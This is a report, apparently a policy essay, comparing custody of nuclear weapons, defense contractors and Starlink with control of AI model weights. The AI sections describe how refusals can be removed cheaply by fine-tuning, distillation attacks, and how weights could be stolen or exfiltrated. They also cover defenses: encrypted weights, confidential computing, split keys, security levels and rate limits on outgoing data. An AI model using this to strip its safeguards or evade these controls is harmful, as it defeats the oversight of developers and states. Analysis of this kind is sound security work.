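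American practice in Europe supports his caution. For many weapons meant for allied forces, US custodians kept the arming plug, which the weapon needed to detonate. With Nike Hercules, an antiaircraft missile that had to stand ready on its launcher, they also kept the motor igniters and controlled the firing console. The government could therefore still divide a sealed weapon between two holders, although this made the weapon somewhat slower to fire.

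### Coded locks

Custody came into question again after the United States agreed to station warheads in Europe for the forces of its NATO allies, because federal law prohibited those allies from possessing them. By 1960 some allied aircraft were on 15-minute alert with American bombs on board. Representative Chet Holifield, the acting chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, accepted that an American guard might have custody of a bomb while the plane was on the ground, but he had no doubt that this custody ended when the plane took off.

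Holifield led a group of committee members to Europe later that year. They reported serious doubts that the alert procedures were legal and recommended a permissive action link, or coded lock, on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons assigned to American as well as allied forces.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memorandum on what such locks could do. Wiesner listed four possible aims, in order of increasing difficulty:

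1. Stop one mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

An electromechanical lock would keep aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles inoperable until it received a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so for the time being technicians would fit a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug and store the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. An official description in the online collection The President and the Bomb lists models that used a single four-digit code. It describes the locks as supplements to administrative controls, so guards and procedures were still necessary.

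A crew could now have a complete weapon and be unable to fire it. How much this changed depended on who had the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer who guarded the weapon. If that officer had the number, readiness and control would be much as they were before the locks. If only a distant headquarters had it, the crew could do nothing without a working communications link. (The same question about who holds the key arises for cryptographic locks on AI models.)

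Wiesner expected the locks to deter unauthorized use by the forces that held the weapons, but he did not think they could fully meet the fourth aim. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers still had to develop the mechanism. A code also cannot stop a person who has obtained it, or an authorized officer who makes a terrible decision. Wiesner's memorandum gave August 1964 as the completion date for the full program, but a presidential directive of June 1965 still called for the locks to be installed at the earliest practicable date.

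### Permission in advance

While custody was moving to the military, Eisenhower was also giving commanders some authority to use the weapons, beginning with air defense. According to the Department of Defense, his 1956 authorization allowed the military to use nuclear weapons against an air attack on the United States without a new order from him, under rules that the secretaries of defense and state approved. The commander of continental air defense was among the officers who could declare the emergency that transferred the AEC's weapons. For air defense, the same command could therefore obtain the weapons and use them without asking the president again.

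Officers still needed the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. Under the 1956 policy *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (in The President and the Bomb), only the president could decide what authority to give in advance. A February 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (also in The President and the Bomb), limited commanders to necessary military targets and to weapons of the necessary size and number, and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

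In late 1959, Eisenhower approved broader instructions for top commanders, which remained in force in the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The instructions for the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. They covered a case in which a nuclear attack had already hit the United States and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs. Censors removed the passage on what the commander could then do, so the released text does not show how far the permission went.

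A president may give a commander advance permission to use nuclear weapons because communications could fail in a war. But if the weapons have coded locks, the commander cannot fire them when the code has to arrive over those same communications. Giving the commander the code in advance solves this problem but removes much of the locks' protection.

### Two arms of one government

Roswell Gilpatrick, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, told the president in April 1961 that moving weapons from the AEC to the Pentagon did not erode civilian control. The AEC disagreed, but Gilpatrick could point out that civilians led both agencies and both answered to the president. At each stage the president could settle the agencies' dispute with an order. Neither agency owned the bombs in its own right, could sell them, or had shareholders to satisfy.

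The dispute shows how a separation of roles can erode inside a state. The AEC depended on the military for staff, storage and communications, and it gave up custody through a series of exceptions, each made for a practical reason. The dispute does not test private custody, because no company was a candidate to hold the stockpile, and the companies and universities that made the weapons gained no right to keep them between 1947 and 1967.

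## Audits and incidents: how far the state controls contractors it depends on

During the custody dispute, the president could settle a disagreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the military with an order. The government controls a weapons contractor less directly, through a contract, inspections and the threat of replacement, and it needs the contractor's employees to do the work. More than 55,000 people work at the laboratories, plants and other sites that contractors run for the NNSA, according to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020). The Energy Department as a whole carries out 90 percent of its mission through management and operating contracts, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

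### Too much oversight or too little

A joint panel of the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration wrote the 2020 review. Its members visited the sites and held discussion groups with federal and contractor staff. In the summer of 2019, they spent a day at each weapons laboratory with perhaps two dozen people.

In 2014, a congressional panel called the relationship between NNSA and its contractors "dysfunctional". The 2020 panel thought the relationship had improved, most clearly among senior managers. At lower levels, some laboratory scientists still did not know whose approval they needed for a particular step, and contractor staff expected a long wait whenever a decision went to headquarters.

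Much of the panel's criticism concerned excessive oversight. A 2019 government report to Congress had listed 91 rules that burdened the contractors, 33 of them about security. The Energy Department and NNSA had imposed 72 percent of the rules, and NNSA agreed to review 16 of the 91 that year. Discussion groups are useful for learning how laboratory staff experience such rules, but they are a poor way to learn whether the rules prevent accidents or theft, because the participants have to comply with them.

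The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found weak control over money and construction. Its *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) draws on interviews with officials and data on NNSA's 28 largest construction projects. By June 2025, the projects with approved budgets were a combined $4.8 billion over budget, up from $2.1 billion in 2023. Two buildings at the Y-12 uranium plant accounted for about 80 percent of the overrun. NNSA's documents and officials often linked overruns to poor project management by the M&O contractors, but also to suppliers and rising prices. This explanation comes from NNSA, the contractors' customer, and the contractors might have given a different one.

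GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* adds that NNSA did little to check its contractors' policies for estimating costs. The contractors had generally underestimated the cost of the fixed-price construction subcontracts completed in fiscal year 2023.

Some contractors have recently gained authority. After a March 2025 memorandum from the secretary of energy, the department's Office of Science let laboratory directors, who are contractor employees, approve major decisions on 20 projects at nine laboratories, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026). The nine laboratories do civilian science, but NNSA was also preparing guidance on changes to independent reviews of its own projects. Officials expected the new approach to save time and money. GAO warned that managers might find problems later, and said it was too early to see any effect.

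The Energy Department also relies on contractors to check their own performance through contractor assurance systems. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) found that neither the department nor its environmental cleanup office has defined what makes such a system effective.

These audits show that the government can own a site and still have trouble managing the company that runs it. They are weak evidence about warhead custody, because the auditors examined budgets, buildings and management.

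### A new operator for Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from the Second World War until 2006. After serious concerns about its management, the government gave the contract to Los Alamos National Security, a partnership of the university, Bechtel and two other companies. The problems continued under the partnership. *New $2.5B contract awarded to manage nuclear weapons lab* (Montoya Bryan, 2018) reported that the laboratory had mishandled plutonium and mistakenly sent nuclear material to other federal sites on a commercial cargo plane. The laboratory had also made no plutonium cores for warheads since 2011 because of safety problems and concerns about accountability.

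The most expensive failure came in 2014. According to Exchange Monitor, a subcontractor had packed a barrel of radioactive waste badly, and it burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. The accident closed the repository for about three years.

Federal officials announced in 2015 that they would not renew the contract because the partnership had missed its performance goals. With all its options, the contract could have run until 2026. The partnership kept running the laboratory until late 2018. NNSA did not release the final request for bids until October 2017, and it allowed four months for the handover after choosing a winner. The government could dismiss the operator of a weapons laboratory, but doing so took about three years.

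In June 2018 NNSA chose Triad National Security from four bidders to run Los Alamos. Triad's members included the University of California, which had been part of every previous operator of the laboratory. Two of the three losing teams also included a member of the outgoing partnership. Bechtel bid with Purdue University, and BWX Technologies bid with Jacobs. Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog group, questioned whether Triad's members could keep clear lines of responsibility.

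The bidders also had some influence over the fee. NNSA's draft terms set it at up to $30 million a year. After companies objected, NNSA raised the maximum to $50 million, about 2 percent of the contract's estimated annual value of $2.5 billion.

Los Alamos had about 12,000 workers at the time. Triad installed a new director, Thom Mason, and most of the workforce stayed. Most workers usually stay when a lab changes operators, according to the National Academies, though top managers are less certain to. When Sandia changed operators in 2017, it lost all its top managers and many middle managers.

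Because the staff stayed, the government could remove a company without losing the people who know how to design a warhead. But a new contract may change less than its announcement suggests, because many of the people and working habits behind earlier failures remain.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the main storage building. They painted slogans and splashed blood on the wall before guards arrested them.

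The activists did not get inside or take any uranium. But a month later the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards had responded badly to the alarms and that the contractors had left important security equipment broken, including a camera that should have shown the intruders. One company ran the plant and another supplied the guards. Federal officials at the site knew or suspected that repairs were late, but told the inspector general they no longer felt able to intervene in how the contractors worked. The guard company lost the job within months.

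NNSA's policy of letting contractors decide how to do their work had therefore extended to the physical security of the uranium. This makes it harder to accept at face value the later complaints that federal rules were too burdensome, especially the 33 about security. Several protections failed together in the break-in, but one incident is not enough to establish how often they fail or whether federal guards would have done better.

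### Talent and replacement

The National Academies panel accepted the usual defense of contractor operation, that it brings in specialists who might not take federal jobs. For that reason, the panel wanted the laboratories to have considerable freedom over pay, benefits and travel.

The advantage has limits. Private employers could often offer better salaries, and in several key areas more than 40 percent of the technical staff had been at their laboratory for less than five years, partly because of rapid hiring for new weapons programs. Contractors run all three American weapons laboratories, so the country has no federally staffed one to compare them with.

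A company can also be good at one kind of weapons work and poor at another. The panel described a parent company whose methods suited the production plant it managed but worked much less well at a laboratory. The panel did not name the company, but Honeywell ran both Sandia and the Kansas City plant at the time.

Defenders of the system point out that the state can replace an operator, and the changes of operator at Los Alamos, Sandia, Pantex and Britain's warhead sites support them. The state has much less freedom to replace a company that owns something its successor would need.

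### Repairing the F-35

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter aircraft with engines from Pratt & Whitney. The US armed forces own more than 800 and plan to buy about 1,700 more. They expect to spend $1.6 trillion operating and supporting the aircraft through 2088, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026).

The Pentagon can own an aircraft without having the right to use the technical data needed to repair it, such as engineering drawings and manuals. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that the Pentagon's rights usually depend on who paid for the development. It has unlimited rights to what companies developed entirely with government money, and narrower rights to what they developed at their own expense. By law it also has unlimited rights to data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except detailed manufacturing or process data, which mechanics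 at a repair depot may need to restore a damaged part.

GAO warned in 2014 that if the F-35 program did not plan early for data and software rights, those rights might later be unavailable or unaffordable. It recommended a long-term intellectual property strategy, which the program issued in July 2025. In the meantime, the warning came true. Program office officials told GAO in 2023 that many projects to help mechanics had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long.

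GAO reported in 2025 that military mechanics could not repair significant corrosion on the F-35 without contractors' help because they lacked the technical data. GAO recommended that the Pentagon check whether mechanics deployed abroad have the information and authority they need. The Pentagon agreed but does not expect to finish the work until 2029.

The armed forces also depend on contractors for software. Air Force officials told GAO that in fiscal year 2025 the program accepted new aircraft that could not perform missions because their software was late. The Navy and Air Force still have to decide whether the government or a contractor should be mainly responsible for the aircraft's information systems, and what intellectual property the government would need if it took on that role. By March 2026 the Pentagon had set up teams to manage the transfer of support work to the two services,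 according to GAO.

GAO calls reliance on a single supplier "vendor lock." Officials told its auditors that a lack of data rights can raise costs and lengthen repairs, because the military can neither do the work itself nor invite other companies to compete for it. The auditors found these problems in equipment ranging from armored vehicles to submarines. However, they chose the five systems they studied because each was known to have problems with data rights, so their findings do not show how common vendor lock is across the Pentagon.

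The share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent by fiscal year 2025. Missing data explains only part of this decline. The program office also blamed shortages of spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion, and said that the program and the armed services had historically put buying aircraft ahead of maintaining them.

Financial incentives did not fix the problem. Under a contract covering 2020 to 2023, the program office paid the contractor performance fees for readiness levels that did not match what the armed services required.

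Lockheed Martin still has much less leverage than a supplier that can switch its product off. The armed services have the aircraft, the pilots and the bombs. If the company stopped all support, the services could keep flying many of the aircraft for some time, though fewer would be available as parts wore out.

### What SpaceX did in Ukraine

Early accounts of how SpaceX used its power over Starlink in Ukraine contained mistakes, and some of the corrections disagree in their details.

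The best-known story is about a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea in September 2022. In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast. Isaacson later retracted this, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea and that Musk had refused their request to enable it, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

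Musk likewise said that SpaceX had never activated the regions in question and had deactivated nothing. But *The Washington Post* stated in a correction, reproduced in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, that Musk had already disabled coverage near the coast before the attack began. In both accounts, Musk refused to extend the service for an attack and did not cut it off partway through.

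The shutdown that Musk reportedly ordered during Ukraine's counteroffensive was a separate event, which Reuters (2025) dated to about September 30, 2022. Reuters reported that SpaceX staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals in areas including Kherson. The outage also affected parts of Donetsk province. One witness lost the connection for several hours and another for several days. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the outage had prevented Ukrainian troops from surrounding Russian forces in Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town.

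SpaceX disputes the report but did not identify any errors in it, and Musk did not comment. There is good evidence that the shutdown happened, because three people knew of the order and others lost service near the front. The evidence about its military effect is weaker. The three insiders could say only that they believed Musk acted out of fear of Russian nuclear retaliation.

At the time, SpaceX was providing the service under several arrangements. It had donated some terminals, and Poland and other governments had bought more. The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) delivered 5,175 terminals in March 2022. It had bought 1,508 of them, and SpaceX had donated the rest. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Ukraine Response* (2025), SpaceX's terms for the purchased terminals barred their use in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. The documents that transferred most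 of the purchased terminals to Ukraine omitted this restriction, and Ukraine's communications agency sent 43 USAID terminals to the two regions between May and August 2022.

USAID told its inspector general that ownership of the terminals and responsibility for them had passed to Ukraine, while SpaceX retained "sole access control, monitoring and enforcement authority" over them. USAID had a reason to say this, since it had been criticized for failing to monitor the terminals. But its description fits what happened, because SpaceX decided whether the terminals worked even though Ukraine owned and possessed them.

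In early 2023 SpaceX restricted the use of Starlink for controlling drones in Ukraine. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly confirmed that the company had acted against offensive use, which she said it had never intended. In mid-2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay for Starlink there. Reuters could not learn the terms of the agreement, but a research firm put its value at $537 million. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell when SpaceX may suspend the service or who can order it to do so.

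Ukraine has also benefited from SpaceX's ability to cut off Starlink. In February 2026 SpaceX agreed with the Ukrainian authorities to stop Russian troops from using the service, and it began to cut off terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with an official Ukrainian system (Kolomychenko, 2026).

New restrictions followed on October 14, 2026. The presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov and the activist Serhii Sternenko, both Ukrainians with links to the government, said SpaceX had slowed drones at the front, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). The limit applied to drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink. It was 160 kilometers per hour, about half the previous speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Two soldiers told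 Cook in mid-November that it was still in place.

It is unclear who ordered the limit. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states as fact that SpaceX acted at the White House's request, but *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (Katola, 2026) presents this only as Sternenko's suggestion. Musk accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed that loophole. He denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield, saying its use was up to the US government.

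In November President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that the Starlink restrictions were back and were hampering the interception of Russian drones, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). He told reporters that SpaceX had denied imposing any restrictions and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe the company.

If Washington ordered the October limit, Ukraine lost control of its drones to a foreign government acting through a company, and the United States showed that it can direct a private network in wartime. If Musk made the decision himself, neither government was in control.

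### Three kinds of dependence

The state depends on a supplier for the weapons laboratories, the F-35 and Starlink, but a supplier's withdrawal would affect each at a different speed.

| What the state depends on | Example | What the state already has | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Weapons laboratories | The site, equipment, most data and finished weapons | New work slows until another operator takes over the staff |
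| Repairs and updates | F-35 | The aircraft, crews and bombs | The aircraft still fly, but fewer are ready over time |
| A live service | Starlink in Ukraine | The terminals | The connection ends at once |

The difference in speed affects how a state can respond. NNSA had about three years to replace the operator of Los Alamos while the laboratory kept working. Ukrainian troops near Kherson had no such time when their service was shut down, and Ukrainian officials who called their Pentagon contacts in a panic got few explanations. A live service can also fail without anyone deciding to stop it. In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for several hours. A Ukrainian commander said the outage affected the entire front.

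An AI model that runs on the developer's servers is a live service like Starlink, while a delivered copy is more like an F-35 in that it needs updates, which for Claude would include new versions of the model. In both cases the military would also need people who understand the model, and many of them would work for the developer.

States can reduce each kind of dependence, usually at a cost. They can own the workplace so that the staff outlast any one company, or buy technical data while suppliers are still competing for the first contract. For a live service, they need a second supplier. Poland pays for about half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, and its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said in April 2025, "In wartime, you want redundancy." Redundancy was hard to buy at the time, because SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit by that July and its nearest rival in low orbit,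 OneWeb, had about 650.

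## What it takes to copy, run and secure an AI model

An AI model's weights are a long list of numbers, so making a second copy of the model takes only a disk and a fast connection, whereas a second Starlink would need thousands of satellites. The length of the list determines how quickly someone can copy the model and how many chips they need to run it.

### The size of a model

If a model has a trillion weights (also called parameters) and each takes up one byte, the file is a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, and fits on a portable drive. A byte is 8 bits, so copying the file means moving 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data center, carries 10 billion bits each second, so at full speed it would copy the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

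To run the model at a useful speed, all its weights have to be in the memory of the chips that run it, called AI accelerators. Some accelerators have 192 gigabytes (GB) each. Six could hold the weights, but engineers would normally use eight, because servers commonly contain eight and users' requests also take up memory.

These estimates are close to the real figures for Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published on October 29, 2026. According to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion weights in a file of 1.06 terabytes. The same connection could carry that file in about 14 minutes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves almost no room for users' requests once the weights are loaded, so the published instructions call for two such servers. One server with eight newer B300 chips, which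 have 2.1 terabytes in total, is enough. vLLM's *inclusionAI/Ring-1T-FP8*, a setup guide for another model of about a trillion weights, lists eight AMD MI300X chips, with 192 GB each, as sufficient.

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 50 billion of its weights to write each token (a word or part of a word). This reduces computing time but not memory use, because the next token may require any of the other weights.

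Compression saves memory. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral also released a 610 GB version, which runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that compresses models, describes a 233 GB version that should fit on a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory. Unsloth found that this level of compression kept 91 percent of the model's accuracy on one measure.

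### One running copy and many

A single running copy can answer many users at once, but every answer takes computing time. Suppose a server with eight chips generates 2,000 tokens a second, and an AI agent running continuously needs 50 of them. The server can support 40 agents, so 10,000 agents would need 250 servers, or 2,000 chips. Real speeds vary widely with the chips and the task, but the number of chips needed grows with the amount of work.

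The chips a developer uses to train a model can also run many copies of it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips over roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At eight chips per copy, that cluster could run 500 copies. Someone with stolen weights and one eight-chip server could run one copy, but repeating the training on that server would take more than 80 years at the same speed per chip.

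Digital Matters estimates that renting such a server costs tens of thousands of dollars a month, which a small company or a criminal group could afford. The claim that anyone with the weights and "enough chips" can run a model leaves open how many chips are enough, which depends on the task. Eight may be enough to search for a weakness in one computer network, while replacing a large staff of analysts might take thousands.

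### A warhead and a set of weights

| Property | Nuclear warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| After a handover | The maker no longer has it | The maker has the original unless it deletes every copy |
| Tracking | A theft leaves an empty space | A theft leaves the original in place |
| Purpose | Destruction | Programming, research, hacking and much else |
| Staying current | Decades, with maintenance | Sometimes less than a year before a better version replaces it |
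| Also needed for use | A missile or aircraft, a crew and often a code | Chips, software and electricity, plus data and equipment for many military tasks |

A contract could require a developer to delete its original after delivering a copy, but the customer would find the deletion hard to verify because inspectors can't show that no other copies exist.

Stolen weights are also hard to track, and SecurityWeek noted that their owner might never find out about the theft. By contrast, *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that it is relatively easy to notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders. A network monitor might detect a terabyte leaving a data center, but only if someone has set it up to look for such transfers and the thief does not carry the data out on a drive.

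Congress could ban private nuclear warheads without taking anything useful from the public, because a warhead has only one purpose. Klyman and Piliero give the example of an AI system that helps scientists design drugs but could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. If Congress banned private possession of the weights of powerful AI models in the same way, it would also take that drug research out of private hands.

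Weights do not wear out, but newer models overtake them. Mistral released Large 3 on December 2, 2025, and by October 31, 2026 it was telling customers to use Large 4 instead (Mistral, 2025). Large 4 improved from 28 to 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming skill, after three more weeks of training. By contrast, the W88 warhead dates from the late 1980s and is still in service. A military that receives a model but no updates may therefore soon have a worse model than its opponents. An old model can still do everything it did on the day of delivery, which will be enough for some purposes.

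### Why a refusal is a weak lock

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. Mistral reports that in its tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate the company measured among open models. The refusals depend on the model's weights, so further training can make the model less likely to refuse.

This further training, called fine-tuning, needs far less data and computing power than making a model from scratch. Klyman and Piliero describe removing common safeguards this way as easy and inexpensive. The developer of a published model can do little about it, because developers lose control once the weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

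Someone who uses a model over the developer's network has less control over it than someone who holds a copy. The customer can send questions and receive answers but cannot change the weights directly, and the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. The model's refusals therefore restrict an ordinary customer more than a thief who has the weights. They also give the developer little power over a military that has full control of a delivered copy, unless a contract or a technical barrier prevents the military from retraining it.

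### Parts that different parties could hold

A delivered copy does not have to include everything the developer has, and its recipient does not have to control all of it:

| Part | What it allows | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted weights | Copying, running and retraining the model | Chips and software |
| Decryption key | Unlocking an encrypted copy | The encrypted weights and chips |
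| Chips | Running or training models | Weights, or the means to train new ones |
| Training data and code | Repeating or improving the training | Skilled staff and many chips |
| Skill | Designing the next version | Data and many chips |

A state could own the chips and hold the key while a company kept the training code. Or the state could hold the weights while the company ran the chips. Either way, one side could stop the other from running that copy.

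Skill is the hardest part to transfer or secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, examines the techniques and design knowledge behind better models. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and an engineer can pass on some of it in a short conversation. A state that took every file from a developer would still need the developer's staff, much as the US government needs the staff of Los Alamos.

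Outsiders can also obtain some of a model's ability without any of these parts, by collecting a large number of its answers and using them to train another model. This is called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI said that six China-based AI companies had done this on a large scale to American models, including Claude and GPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distilled model is different from the original and may be weaker. But outsiders can learn a little of what a model can do from every answer it gives, and they learn nothing comparable from a nuclear bomb in storage.

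### Coded locks for models

Klyman and Piliero report that Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", a counterpart to the coded locks on American bombs. Matheny wanted a safety technology that the United States would be glad to see its competitors use too. Engineers already have some of the parts needed to build it.

**Encrypted weights.** Software can encrypt a model's weights so that the file is useless without a key, which is a secret number. A military could then store the encrypted file on its own disks while someone else held the key, just as a bomber crew can have a bomb without the code.

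The protection weakens when the model runs, because chips cannot calculate with encrypted weights at a practical speed and the computer has to decrypt them first. Unless the chip itself hides the decrypted weights, whoever controls the computer can then save a copy. A crew that learns the code for one bomb can use that bomb once, but someone who saves the decrypted weights can run the model on any suitable machine for as long as they like without needing the key again.

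**Confidential computing.** This technique addresses that weakness by decrypting the weights only inside protected hardware. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity into each chip.
2. The chip produces a signed report of the code it is running, which engineers call attestation.
3. The holder of the decryption key checks the report and releases the key only to a genuine chip running approved code.
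4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read, and encrypts any secret data before sending it out.

If the key disappears whenever the machine restarts, the key holder can refuse to send it again. The customer then has the chips and the encrypted weights but needs the key holder's permission to use them after each restart. This is closer to a coded lock than ordinary encryption is, but the customer could lose access to the model in wartime if the connection to the key holder failed.

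Current hardware does not fully provide this protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for protecting models against the most capable states, written with help from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. It finds that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers do not promise security against physical attacks. That is a serious gap if the aim is to restrain a military that has the server in its own building. The chips also have no defense against someone who combines several permitted operations to extract the weights. The draft calls for tamper protection and advises companies to approach chipmakers early, because new security features take years to develop.

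**Split keys.** A key can also be divided so that no single party has all of it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method based on simple geometry. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three parties one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses at 7. One party alone cannot, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

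A government and a developer could each hold a share of the key, so that both would have to agree before anyone unlocked the weights. This resembles the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear missile. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same idea as an organizational rule, requiring two people to authorize critical operations on the most powerful models. A split key no longer ensures joint control if someone saves the whole key after the parties combine their shares. It also gives each necessary party a veto, so a developer could disable a military system by withholding its share.

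If the developer has the original weights in readable form, even perfect encryption of the delivered copy restrains only the customer. This problem does not arise with a bomb, because the factory has no second, unlocked version of it. For the same encryption to restrain the developer, the developer would have to train the model on machines from which its own staff could not extract the weights.

### How well developers guard their weights

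The state may also worry that a third party will steal a company's weights. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND:

- SL1 protects against amateurs.
- SL2 protects against most professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3 is likely to stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees.
- SL4 is likely to stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hackers.
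- SL5 might plausibly stop most of those hackers' top-priority operations.

The report identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-authored the report.

Companies started using the language of weight security faster than they put the protection in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 companies whose published safety policies covered weight security by 2025. An earlier comparison of companies' plans, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4.

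In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading developers at roughly SL3, below the level designed to withstand states. This is a commentator's judgment, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the relevant systems, but recent lapses at Anthropic give it some support. In March 2026, a badly configured system revealed information about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. In April, unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. None of these incidents involved a reported theft of weights, so they are better evidence of carelessness than of what a determined thief could take.

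Anthropic has made some progress. Its February 2026 risk report described a system that lets only approved programs run and a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The commentary classifies the first as an SL4 measure. The second falls short of SL4 because Anthropic enforces the limit through the network, and SL4 requires it to be enforced in hardware.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps protect a model's weights because they are so large. A terabyte takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, more than nine days at 10 megabits, and about three months at one megabit. The slower rates give guards time to notice a theft, and the model can still answer questions because text takes up very little space. The limit gives less protection to a compressed model, and none against someone who walks out with a drive.

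Thiergart and colleagues combine such a limit with other barriers. Their draft keeps the weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only approved code. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but its members are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

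The physical security rules come largely from US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. But the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager would certify that the building met them. Contractors had left security equipment broken before the break-in at Y-12, so a state that depended on these weights would have reason to send its own inspectors.

### What someone can do with the weights alone

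Anyone with a model's weights, suitable software and a server or two can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring for as long as the hardware lasts. They can also make more copies and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Mistral Large 4 gives an idea of how much this could help a hacker. It scored 79 percent on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing real flaws in open-source software, and some customers already use it to probe their own applications for ways to break in, according to Stanciuc. An attacker would want the same skills, although a shortage of chips or a well-defended target could still limit the damage.

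The weights contribute much less to an air strike, which also takes current intelligence, aircraft and bombs. They also don't provide the staff and computing power needed to make the next version of the model.

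## The court record on Claude in classified military networks

The US military has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 it has also had Claude Gov, a group of models that is the closest real test of a delivered copy. Anthropic makes these models for national security agencies and supplies them through partner companies.

Outsiders know how the arrangement worked because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the terms of use in early 2026, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The fullest account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a different law.

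### How usage limits enter a military contract

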